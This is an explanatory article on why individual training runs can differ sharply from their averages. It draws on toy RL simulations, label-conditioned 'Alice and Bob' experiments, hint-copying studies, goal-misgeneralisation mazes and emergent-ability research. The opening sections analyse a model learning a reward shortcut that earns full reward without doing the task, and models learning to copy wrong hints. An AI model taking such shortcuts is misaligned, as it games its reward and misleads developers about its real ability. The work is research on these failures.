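Equal rewards are a special case, so Geodesic also considers a choice with unequal rewards, between faithful work and a shortcut. The model can solve only 80% of the tasks properly, so faithful work earns an average reward of 0.8. The shortcut earns the full reward of 1 every time without doing the task.

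Concentration implies that the policy eventually settles on the shortcut. This can take a long time because a common behaviour with a slightly lower reward can get larger updates than a rare one with a higher reward. Suppose faithful work starts at 15%, the shortcut at 5% and useless answers at 80%. The average reward is 0.17. The update to the logit for faithful work is 0.15 × 0.63 = 0.0945, more than twice the shortcut's 0.05 × 0.83 = 0.0415. At 95% faithful work, 4% shortcut and 1% useless answers, the average reward has reached 0.8. The update for faithful work is then zero, while the shortcut's is still 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008.

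In Geodesic's exact simulations, a model that started with equal probabilities of faithful work and the shortcut learned the shortcut. When the shortcut's starting probability was low enough, the model learned faithful work first, then moved to the shortcut with further training. This early lead also depends on the form of the update, because under the replicator equation the shortcut would gain on faithful work from the first step, whatever their shares.

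Sampling made the outcome less predictable. Runs from some starting points had widely different results after the same number of steps. Some runs sampled the shortcut early and learned it, even from a starting point where exact updates would have led to faithful work.

If half the runs had settled on each behaviour when training stopped, their average reward would be 0.9, although no run would be near 0.9. In this case, a developer could see the split by comparing the rewards of individual runs, but a developer who kept the run with the highest reward would choose the shortcut.

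### Do the toy models describe real training?

Geodesic says that its simulations do not prove that the same effects occur in large language models. It lists as an open question what range of outcomes would result from training a language model repeatedly from the same starting point.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) defines a strategy as a group of answers whose probabilities rise and fall together when training updates the model. On the MATH problems, these groups roughly matched recognisable solution methods. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, three common algorithms for training language models (GRPO, DAPO and GSPO) soon concentrate nearly all the probability for a question on a single strategy. This holds with high probability over the randomness of training, as long as accuracy stays strictly between 0% and 100%.

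The theorem doesn't establish which strategy will dominate or whether it would be the same one in repeated runs. Huang and colleagues studied a different problem in their experiments, the abrupt drop in accuracy that can occur late in training. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternative strategies and expect an occasional run to avoid it.

Many training recipes penalise a model for moving away from its starting probabilities, usually measured by KL divergence. Huang and colleagues show that a fixed penalty can't prevent concentration on one strategy if the best strategy's reward is far enough above the second-best's. When strategies have equal rewards, however, the usual KL penalty discourages any drift from the starting ratio of their probabilities. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty gives each strategy a probability proportional to $w_i(0)\,e^{r_i/\beta}$,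 where $w_i(0)$ is its starting probability, $r_i$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, so equal rewards leave that ratio unchanged.

Real models can also choose different strategies for different prompts, whereas the simple mixture uses the same weights for every prompt. *Select and Improve* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which reinforcement learning settled on a single format or strategy. In one, the format that won was not always the best performer, while in the other, the most accurate strategy won. In the paper's own experiments, the model instead learned to use different strategies for different types of problem. A model that does this can keep several strategies in use, so training does not have to end with only one.

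Other experiments have tested how training changes behaviour that the reward doesn't target. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. Following suggestions was useful during training, so this is evidence that training selected for a habit correlated with reward, rather than that chance decided between equally rewarded behaviours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way of measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports that the method held up across several training set-ups and models.

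In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small neural networks to reach an object in a maze, which is a closer match to the choice between A and B. An agent that learns to reach a red cross could be heading for red things or for crosses, and both habits earn full reward. To see which habit each agent had learned, they put it in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first over 100 attempts per pair.

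The agents chose fairly consistently, and a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to matter more than colour, which Brown and Young attribute to a known bias in this type of network. The two habits were therefore not equally likely from the start, and many copies of such an agent would probably split unevenly between them, unlike the runs in the A-and-B example.

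Agents also still valued features of their first goal after a second stage of training with a new goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned to value the new feature less. This is similar to how an early lead grows in the softmax model, except that here the lead came from earlier training rather than luck.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so they could not measure how often two copies of the same agent would come to prefer different objects. However, they built a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals alone, using 57 fitted parameters shared across all 298 agents. On sequences it had not been fitted to, it outperformed the alternatives they tried. If the seed had largely determined each agent's preferences, a method that ignores it should have done poorly.

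## Has this been shown in language models?

Researchers have trained language models that become accurate under one condition and almost always wrong under another. The effect is clearest in models they deliberately trained to behave this way. Training on ordinary data has produced weaker versions of it.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built their Alice-and-Bob model to test their theory of policy selection. The questions come from ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, and the labels A and B are unrelated to the right answers.

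The first of two training stages was supervised fine-tuning on 1,500 example answers, in which Alice answers correctly on A and refuses on B, while Bob does the reverse. Each answer gives the character's name, then either an option's letter or a 0, which counts as a refusal.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all labelled A. The model earned a reward for a correct answer, whichever name it gave. Bob refuses A questions, so only Alice's answers could earn a reward, and training made Alice more likely. But Alice refuses B questions, so the model came to refuse them, although it saw none at this stage.

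The table shows the accuracy of four open models on held-out questions before and after the second stage. Barzdukas and colleagues report the A and B figures, which are means over five runs. The last column is calculated from those figures for a test with equal numbers of A and B questions.

| Model | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Average of A and B (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.0% → 63.0% | 40.4% → 0% | 40.2% → 31.5% |
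| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% | 38.4% → 39.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% | 33.0% → 32.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% | 45.4% → 45.9% |

For the largest model, accuracy on A doubled and accuracy on B disappeared, but the average rose by only half a point. That rise is too small to mean much, since accuracy on A varied by about 2.5 points between runs.

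There is a simple reason why the average stays nearly flat. Suppose the model answers as Alice with probability $w$ and as Bob otherwise, and whichever character is willing to answer is right with probability $p$. Accuracy is then $wp$ on A and $(1-w)p$ on B, so the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,wp + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-w)\,p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p$$

The mixture weight $w$ cancels out of the average, which therefore depends only on $p$. Training can turn an even mixture into pure Alice or pure Bob without changing the average.

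The figures for Gemma 3 27B fit this closely. Before the second stage, its accuracies on A and B added up to 90.7%, which is the formula's estimate of $p$. Afterwards, its accuracy on A was 91.8%. The model had hardly got better at science questions, and its score on A doubled because it stopped answering as Bob. Here the average is a fair measure of the model's skill, while the rising A curve would mislead a developer.

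The smallest model fits less well, because its two accuracies add up to 80.4% before the second stage and it scored only 63.0% on A afterwards. Training may have reduced its accuracy. Alternatively, it may have started out choosing the answering character more than half the time under each label. The test could have exaggerated this preference by always taking the model's most likely output.

The average looks much better when most of the test questions are labeled A. If 80% were, Gemma 3 27B's average would rise from 46% to 73%, and even the smallest model's from 40% to 50%. A developer who built a test to resemble the training questions would probably have a mix like this, or no B questions at all.

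Barzdukas and colleagues also trained some copies of the smallest model on B questions instead, which produced opposed groups of runs. On A questions, the runs trained on A score 63% on average and those trained on B score 0%. An equal number of each would average 31.5%. The model scored 40% before the second stage, so a reader who saw only the average might conclude that reinforcement learning had mildly damaged every run.

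Here, the choice of training questions determined which group a run joined, whereas the earlier toy examples involved chance. The results support the concentration theorem but can't test amplification, because Alice and Bob never earned the same reward.

### Other versions of the experiment

A refusal is an easy way to fail, so Barzdukas and colleagues also tried a version in which neither character refuses. Each character now answers the questions it used to refuse with the letter after the correct one (B instead of A, or A instead of D). Training on the questions labeled A raised accuracy on them from 40% to 65% and lowered accuracy on the questions labeled B from 40% to 15%, so the average was 40% both before and after.

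Accuracy on B stayed above zero because the model can't always identify the right answer, and moving a wrong letter along by one sometimes gives the right one. If its errors on 35% of questions are spread evenly over the three wrong options, about 12% of the shifted answers should be correct by chance, which is close to the 15% observed.

In another version, without labels, Alice answered ARC-Easy questions and refused those from RACE-Middle, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on RACE-Middle alone raised accuracy there from 17.2% to 34.3%, while accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 36.5% to 0%. The model had already scored 34.3% on RACE-Middle before this training when the researchers made it answer as Bob, so the training doubled accuracy there without making Bob any better at the task.

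The average over the two tasks fell from 26.9% to 17.2%. The mixture weight no longer cancels out when one task is harder than the other, so the average falls if training selects the character who answers the harder questions. Training on ARC-Easy instead would presumably have raised the average by the same process.

The effect also occurs when the characters have no names. In one experiment, the model learned to answer A questions correctly and refuse B questions when it reasoned in English, and to do the opposite when it reasoned in Chinese. Reinforcement learning on B questions rewarded only the final answer, but the share of B answers with Chinese reasoning rose from 42% to 97%. On A questions, it rose from 40% to 95%. Averaged over three runs, accuracy rose from 38% to 87% on B and fell from 55% to 11% on A. The average of the two accuracies therefore rose by 2.5 points while accuracy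 on A fell by 44 points.

Barzdukas and colleagues also scaled the mixture up to twenty policies and six labels, A to F. Each policy answered under a different set of three labels and refused under the rest. Training on A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the others.

A final version, which used years as labels, is relevant to amplification. Three policies answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused questions with later labels. They supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer these questions, so they earned equal rewards. The 2025 policy started with about three times as many examples as the 2026 policy. After training,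 the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, at least four times as often as the 2026 policy. Amplification would increase this ratio, but chance in sampling could also have done so.

Another round of training on questions labelled 2026 moved the model to the 2026 policy. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at 0% throughout, because training could only switch the model between policies it already had, and none of them answered those questions. Developers who kept retraining such a model on recent questions would see it score well after every round and then fail the following year.

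### The hint experiment

Soubki and colleagues ran an arithmetic experiment that rewarded only correct answers. It produced two opposed groups of questions, even though they had not first taught the model two characters. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model, and gave it four-option multiple-choice problems such as (36 + 22) × 6. A typical hint was a user's guess that the answer was B.

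The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training condition. A sixth condition had no hints. Each condition had three seeds, making 18 runs, and each run used 1,600 questions with eight sampled answers per question. For a given seed, all six conditions used the same arithmetic problems in the same order, so differences between them come from the hints rather than the problems.

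To measure copying, the researchers tested every model on 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. If $h$ is the option that the first hint suggests, the measure for one question is

$$D = P(\text{answer } h \mid \text{hint suggests } h) - P(\text{answer } h \mid \text{hint suggests another wrong option})$$

The average of $D$ over the questions is 0 for a model that ignores hints, even if it always picks the same letter, and 1 for a model that always copies them. The subtraction removes wrong answers that the model would have given without the hint.

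Models in the 50%, 75% and 90% conditions ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions, changing the hint had almost no effect. An average over all 18 runs would make it look as if the models followed hints about half the time, but the runs didn't behave that way in any of the six conditions.

The dividing line makes sense if the model was poor at arithmetic. Always copying the hint earns an average reward equal to the share of hints that are right, while guessing among four options earns 25%. Copying earns twice as much as guessing when half the hints are right, the same when a quarter are right, and less when a tenth are. The researchers also limited answers to 16 tokens, which left the model little room to work through a problem. They don't report how well the model did without hints, so this explanation is an inference.

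A model can't give the right answer when it picks the wrong option in the hint, so its accuracy on questions with wrong hints is at most $1 - D$. For the models that followed almost every wrong hint, that limit is close to 0%. Soubki and colleagues don't report these models' accuracy on questions with right hints, but it is probably close to 100%, because a model that copies without checking would copy right hints too.

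If so, average training accuracy roughly equals the share of hints that are right. In the 90% condition, the average accuracy of a model that began near the chance level of 25% would rise to about 90%, while its accuracy on questions with wrong hints would fall from about 25% to almost zero.

Unlike Alice, who behaves differently under different labels, these models seem to have learned one habit and applied it everywhere. The two groups of questions differ only in whether the hint was right. An evaluator could see the split by sorting the results by whether the hint matched the answer key. Sorting by topic or difficulty would miss it, because both kinds of hint occur in every category.

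### Splits that nobody built in

These experiments arguably made a split very easy to obtain. Barzdukas and colleagues trained two opposed characters into their models before reinforcement learning began, and Soubki and colleagues gave a very small model an easy shortcut.

Barzdukas and colleagues accept much of this. They say their construction is deliberately simple and artificial and may not closely resemble natural failures. They offer it as proof that success in training and success elsewhere can diverge in a structured way. Their result for the 27-billion-parameter model is a good answer to the worry about size. They also removed the labels and the names in separate experiments, but found it hard to make all these changes at once. These results don't show how often ordinary training leaves a model with opposed policies to choose between.

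Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide a more natural case in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 answerable competition mathematics problems. They then tested the models on unanswerable problems, such as ones missing a necessary number. The right response was "I don't know", which the prompt explicitly allowed.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in one test set of word problems before training and 8% after. The other three models ended at 0% or 1% on the same set. Policy selection could plausibly explain these results. "I don't know" could never earn a reward during training, so always giving an answer earned at least as much reward as declining when information was missing.

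The opposite movement was fairly small, because these models rarely declined to begin with, and it was largely avoidable. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Two other models reached about 80%. The fourth, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reached only 4% and improved substantially only when at least 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly stayed within 5 points of its earlier level, although it fell by as much as 10 points on one small test.

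Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary data can also produce splits. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. About 250 of the training examples teach the model to reject false claims about inventions, such as the one implied by asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also rejected true claims phrased the same way. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it denied that he had.

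To check the cause, Murray and colleagues trained versions of the model with different numbers of these examples. All the versions rejected more than 90% of false claims, but they rejected fewer true claims when the researchers removed some of the examples or added examples of accepting true claims. A test containing only false claims would give all these versions a high score and hide this difference.

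The format of a question can act much like the A and B labels. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions in the style of the data-extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training data, without changing their content. The model's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which hadn't had the same fine-tuning, changed only slightly.

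Adding LaTeX, a typesetting code, to mathematics problems had a similar effect. Many examples in one of Tülu 3's training sets pair LaTeX questions with answers that use a piece of mathematical software. The finished model has no access to this software and sometimes invents its output. When LaTeX was added to new problems, the model tried to use the software 50% more often and its accuracy fell. The effect remained after the model's later reinforcement learning on mathematics. These drops are much smaller than the fall to zero in the Alice-and-Bob experiments, but they were unintended.

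Murray and colleagues also found similar errors in leading commercial models from late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rejected the statement that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the correct sum. The researchers used an automated search for such failures, so their results don't show how common the failures are in normal use. They couldn't trace these errors to particular training examples, which they had been able to do with Tülu 3.

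All these comparisons start from a condition that the researchers already suspected. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for opposed groups without starting from such a condition. They trained 710 language models, ranging from BERT to GPT-2, to recognise toxic online comments. Models that did better on comments from the same population as the training data generally also did better on comments from a different population. But the researchers found a subset of about 25,000 comments from the different population, roughly half the total, on which those better models tended to do worse.

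The pattern was stronger in chest X-rays. Across 1,800 image models, the correlation between accuracy on X-rays from familiar hospitals and accuracy on those from unfamiliar hospitals was 0.86. In a subset containing 77% of the unfamiliar X-rays, the correlation was −0.60. The overall trend could still be positive because accuracy on the remaining X-rays rose enough to outweigh the drop in this subset.

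Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets to make the correlation as low as possible, which could produce a negative correlation by chance. To guard against this, they chose the examples using one set of models and checked the correlation on another. Their study compares different finished models rather than stages of a single training run, so it doesn't show that training made any one model worse on these examples. Correlation also measures how consistent a trend is rather than how steep, so the better models might be only slightly less accurate on these subsets.

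## Do individual training runs look like their average?

Individual training runs often look very different from their average. A smoothly rising curve can come from runs that each improved suddenly at different times, and a middling final score can come from runs that either mastered the task or failed it. In one set of experiments, runs with the same training setup learned to prefer different objects. Other setups give nearly the same result every time, and small differences between runs are often noise in the test.

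### Sudden learning behind a gradual curve

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, because they usually plotted learning as the average of a group of animals or people. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, quotes Krechevsky's complaint from the 1930s that researchers can get valid information about behaviour only by studying individuals. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn categories, recounts the psychologist William Estes's 1956 warning that the same average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves.

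Suppose five animals learn a task, the first on trial 10 and the others on trials 20, 30, 40 and 50. Each animal responds correctly 10% of the time before it learns the task and 90% of the time afterwards.

| Trial | Animals that have learned the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 5 | 10% |
| 15 | 1 of 5 | 26% |
| 25 | 2 of 5 | 42% |
| 35 | 3 of 5 | 58% |
| 45 | 4 of 5 | 74% |
| 55 | 5 of 5 | 90% |

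Each animal learns in a single trial, and none ever performs at 26%, 42%, 58% or 74%. But the average climbs by 16 points every ten trials, which looks like steady improvement with practice.

More generally, suppose every learner goes from accuracy $a_0$ to accuracy $a_1$ in one step, and let $F(t)$ be the share of learners that have done so by time $t$. The average is then

$$m(t) = a_0 + (a_1 - a_0)\,F(t)$$

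The average curve has the same shape as the cumulative distribution of learning times. Its slope depends on how spread out those times are and doesn't show how quickly any one learner improves. If every animal that hasn't yet learned has a 5% chance of learning on each trial, the fraction that has learned by trial $t$ is $F(t) = 1 - 0.95^t$. About half the animals have learned by trial 14, three quarters by trial 28 and 90% by trial 45. Although each animal learned all at once, the average rises quickly at first and then levels off, like the classic textbook learning curve.

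Records of individual animals often look like steps. The group average rises gradually, but individual animals tend to go abruptly from the untrained level of responding to about the level of a well-trained animal. Researchers have seen this in pigeons learning to peck at a signal for food, rabbits and rats learning to blink at a signal, rats learning to visit a feeder, rats in plus-shaped mazes, and mice in water mazes.

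According to *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning*, a group curve combines differences in whether a bee learns at all, how many trials it needs before its first response, and how reliably it responds after that. Most of the bees in that study that responded at all did so on the second trial, after experiencing the signal and the reward together only once. The group curve, however, suggested that bees needed at least three trials to reach their full level of responding.

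Individual learning can also be gradual. Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, studied rats that were learning to approach a food dispenser. He fitted a flexible curve to each rat's response rates, as Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam had suggested in 2004. The rats often started responding late, but their response rates then increased relatively gradually. A model in which learning builds up steadily, but a rat responds only once its learning passes a threshold, fitted the data just as well. A late start can therefore come from gradual learning that doesn't affect behaviour at first.

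Language models can also acquire an ability suddenly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints from throughout training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable weights), with ten seeds for each. In one test, the model had to predict the next number in a sequence that had started to repeat. The researchers looked for the first checkpoint at which the right number was the model's most likely output.

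Models of the same size reached this point at different times in different runs, and larger models reached it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of each 143,000-step run, so the change could still have taken hundreds of steps. It would look sudden on a graph of the whole run, but averaging ten such runs would make it look gradual.

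The model also changed internally, so the jump was not just a side effect of counting only the most likely output. Baherwani and colleagues linked the jump to attention patterns, which determine how much the model uses each earlier word when it predicts the next one. They copied the patterns of the 16 most influential attention heads (the components that produce these patterns) from the checkpoint after the jump into the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the improvement.

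Even a single run's curve can average over several sudden changes. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained a small model to calculate 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of the input bits. The overall loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply when the model learned the rule for a particular output bit. Runs with different random seeds learned the rules in different orders and at different times, so two runs with the same loss could have learned different bits.

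### When averaging strengthens a relationship

Averaging over runs can also make two measurements look more closely linked than they are in any one run. Researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning often track entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next words. Entropy usually falls during training as the model becomes more certain, and accuracy tends to level off when entropy gets low. Many training methods are therefore designed to keep entropy high, in the hope that accuracy will keep rising.

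*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that this pattern looks striking partly because researchers plot heavily averaged curves. An earlier study it gives as an example averaged 11 runs, and the paper's own version of the plot averages 12. Averaging reduces noise, but it also removes the differences between runs, so a weak or inconsistent trend can look robust.

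A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that entropy $x$ and accuracy $y$ in run $r$ both follow a shared trend $s_t$ over training, in opposite directions, and that each also has fluctuations of its own:

$$x_{r,t} = -s_t + e_{r,t}, \qquad y_{r,t} = s_t + f_{r,t}$$

Let the trend have a variance of 1 over the course of training, and let all the fluctuations be independent with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging over $N$ runs leaves the trend alone and divides the variance of the fluctuations by $N$, so the correlations are

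$$\text{one run: } \frac{-1}{1+\sigma^2} \qquad\qquad \text{average of } N \text{ runs: } \frac{-1}{1+\sigma^2/N}$$

If $\sigma^2 = 4$, the correlation between entropy and accuracy is −0.20 in a single run and −0.75 in the average of 12. Entropy accounts for 56% of the variation in accuracy in the averaged curves but only 4% in a single run, so a developer would learn very little about that run's accuracy by watching its entropy.

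The shared trend in this model is real, and averaging is a good way to find it. Whether the average exaggerates the link depends on why the runs fluctuate. If accuracy fluctuates only because the test has few questions, a single run understates the link and the average estimates it better. It therefore seems a little too strict to argue, as Jia and colleagues do, that a strong relationship should remain visible within individual runs.

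Jia and colleagues present limited evidence about individual runs. The separate curves they show come from different training methods rather than from repeated runs of one method with different seeds, and they call the comparison descriptive. They also directly tested whether raising entropy helps by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in three runs. Two used different methods to raise entropy for the first 500 steps, and then all three followed the same standard recipe for another 500. Both methods raised entropy, but neither led to higher final accuracy than the run without them. Jia and colleagues accept that other ways of controlling entropy might help.

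### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Runs that differ only in timing should reach about the same score if training lasts long enough, but other runs end far apart. In the recipe from Sumit and colleagues where one run scored 0.9%, the other two must have averaged about 85%. Some seeds of the smaller Pythia models had still not learned to continue the number sequence when training ended, while all ten seeds had learned it at each of the two largest sizes.

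Three or ten runs are too few to show the shape of a distribution. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch with hundreds of seeds on tasks such as adding long numbers. For addition, the training numbers had up to 35 digits and the test numbers had 40. At many model sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of runs at high accuracy and another at low.

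The smallest models all failed. A cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers or two attention heads per layer, and its share of the runs then grew gradually with size. Average accuracy also rose fairly smoothly, so it is a better guide here to how the chance of success changes than the most common score, which jumped suddenly at a larger size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could easily see a jump too, and might conclude that smaller models can't learn the ability, when they sometimes do.

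Ordinary test accuracy might not reveal which runs had failed. One-layer models could never do the longer additions, even though they were perfect on numbers of the lengths seen in training.

Average accuracy can fall even as successful runs improve, if fewer runs succeed. Suppose 60% of small-model runs succeed, and those runs average 70% accuracy. With a larger model, 40% of runs succeed, and those average 85%. If failed runs score zero, the overall average drops from 42% to 34%. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a counting task, where average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size but the average among successful runs did not.

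Counting an answer as correct only if every digit was right might have exaggerated the gap between the clusters. A model that gets each of 40 digits right 90% of the time, independently, would get the whole answer right only 1.5% of the time, while a model with 99.9% accuracy per digit would do so 96% of the time. To check this, Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst-predicted symbol in each answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves, and found that the runs still formed clusters.

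They found the same pattern in larger language models. Because they could not afford to train these from scratch many times, they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then trained the whole model on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using 80 different random resets for each mixture.

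| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | MMLU accuracy of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or higher |
| More than 20% | All around or above 25% |

The runs in the cluster near 0% scored below the 25% expected from guessing because they had not learned to give answers in the required format. If half the runs scored 0% and the other half 30%, the average would be 15%. A reader who saw only the average might think that training had made all the models worse than chance, when half of them were slightly better. For the 10% mixture, a statistical test confirmed that the distribution of loss across runs had more than one peak (p < 0.001).

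This kind of split seems most likely when a model has barely enough capacity or data to learn the task. With 10% MMLU questions, all 80 runs of a model three times as large scored around or above chance, but at lower shares of MMLU questions that model also split into two clusters. Large models could therefore split this way on tasks that are hard for them, although Zhao and colleagues did not test this at the scale of leading models.

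Repeated runs don't always form two distinct clusters, even when some succeed and others fail. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) compared several reinforcement learning methods on a simulated medical treatment, with 50 seeds per method. The agent could give a medicine that reduced the patient's symptoms but had harmful side effects. It could also visit four gene sites on a grid, and visiting three of them in a particular order, one of them twice, started a lasting recovery.

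The table compares four of the methods. TCIRL, which Corazza and colleagues propose, infers the hidden sequence during training. DQN uses a neural network. Its first version receives the last four steps as input, while the second receives only the current one. Q-learning, a simpler standard method, also receives only the current state. The return is the total reward in an episode.

| Method | Average final return | Episodes that reach recovery | Runs that reach it in most episodes |
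|---|---|---|---|
| TCIRL | 83.6 | At least 98% in every run | 100% |
| DQN, last four steps | 38.1 | 65.9% | 68% |
| Q-learning | 32.0 | 42.2% | 50% |
| DQN, current step only | 10.6 | 1.4% | 0% |

Q-learning runs recovered the patient in 42.2% of episodes overall, but individual runs varied widely. Half of the 50 runs recovered the patient in most of their episodes, while 16 did so in 15% or fewer. The returns formed a dense cluster at the low end and a broad spread above it, so the runs did not form two equal and opposite groups.

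The Q-learning agents started with a dose of the medicine in 95% of their episodes, so the runs also didn't choose opposite treatments. The runs differed in how often they went on to complete the gene sequence.

Sorting the runs of the DQN that saw four steps into successes and failures would be unreliable, because individual runs' performance kept changing. During the last 20 of 501 evaluations, 39 of its 50 runs dropped at least once from reaching recovery in 90% or more of their episodes to 20% or less. A single test at the end of training would classify many of these runs by how they happened to be performing at the time. The TCIRL runs stayed close together, and their average would describe them well.

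In all these splits, some runs succeed at a task and others fail. A run that can't add 40-digit numbers or answer in the right format hasn't learned an opposing way of doing the task.

### Runs that learn different goals

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that different training runs produced agents that played a simple maze game well but had opposite preferences. Their work built on an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to reach a yellow line. In new mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, that agent usually went to the gem, as if it had learned to look for yellow things rather than lines.

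The original version took about 40 hours to train on a graphics processor. Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the mazes and cut this to 40 minutes, which let them train more than 1,000 agents in total. In their first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach the yellow line, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. They then gave every agent the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded which of two objects it reached first.

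An agent heading for one object sometimes walks over the other by accident. When the researchers made one object invisible, an agent still stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to the yellow line, so they treated reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the earlier experiment, though several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents went for the line, while others still went for the gem. Most still reached an object quickly, so they differed mainly in preference rather than ability.

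The explanation seems to be how the agents process colour. They receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either channel and earn the same reward. If it relies on the red channel, it will have trouble detecting a green line, so it will probably go to the yellow gem. If it relies on the green channel, it can detect both objects and may go to the one that is also a line. This resembles the earlier example of behaviours A and B, which earned equal rewards in training but differed on a held-out test.

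To test the explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents divided roughly evenly between the two, although many had no strong preference. Their choices between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line, so something other than the colour channel must also have affected their preferences. The comparison was also not perfectly even, because the agents that preferred the red line lost some of their ability to navigate, unlike those that preferred the green line.

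Averaging over the agents would hide this disagreement, but their separate results show it. Each agent was tested on 1,000 mazes, so chance would typically move its result by only about 1.6 percentage points. That is far less than the gap between the 80% expected from an agent that fully prefers one object and the 20% expected from one that fully prefers the other.

Whether the agents look alike also depends on the test. Most of the agents agreed when offered the red line and the yellow gem, so a researcher who ran only that test might conclude that the seed hardly mattered. The disagreement became obvious only when the researchers changed the colour of the line.

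Unusual runs can be even rarer. In a further experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Even if such an agent always did the opposite of the other 511, it would change the average by only 0.2 percentage points.

These results address a gap in the work of Brown and Young, who used only one seed per agent. But agents in small mazes with pure colours are very different from language models. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite D'Amour and colleagues as evidence that the problem is wider. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models in several fields with new seeds, and found that the models performed equally well on the standard test but differently on data unlike their training data. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also cite Sellam and colleagues, who found a similar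 effect in language models, including a few runs that stood out on a measure of gender bias. Neither result, as they describe it, shows that the runs split into two opposed groups.

### When differences between runs are mostly noise

Repeated runs can also appear to differ when they don't, because each run's score comes from a limited test. This is a serious problem in robotics, where every attempt takes time on a physical machine. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four kinds of robot policy to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. He tested each model on an inexpensive robot arm, usually with ten fixed arrangements of the balls.

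When Cowling tested the same model twice, the two results differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10. This is close to the average difference of 1.8 that chance alone would produce if each attempt had a 50% chance of success. So if two seeds score 7 and 5 out of 10, we have no good reason to think that one is better. Two identical policies with a 50% success rate would differ by five or more successes, such as 8 against 3, about 4% of the time. With four seeds there are six pairs to compare, so a large gap in at least one pair is more likely.

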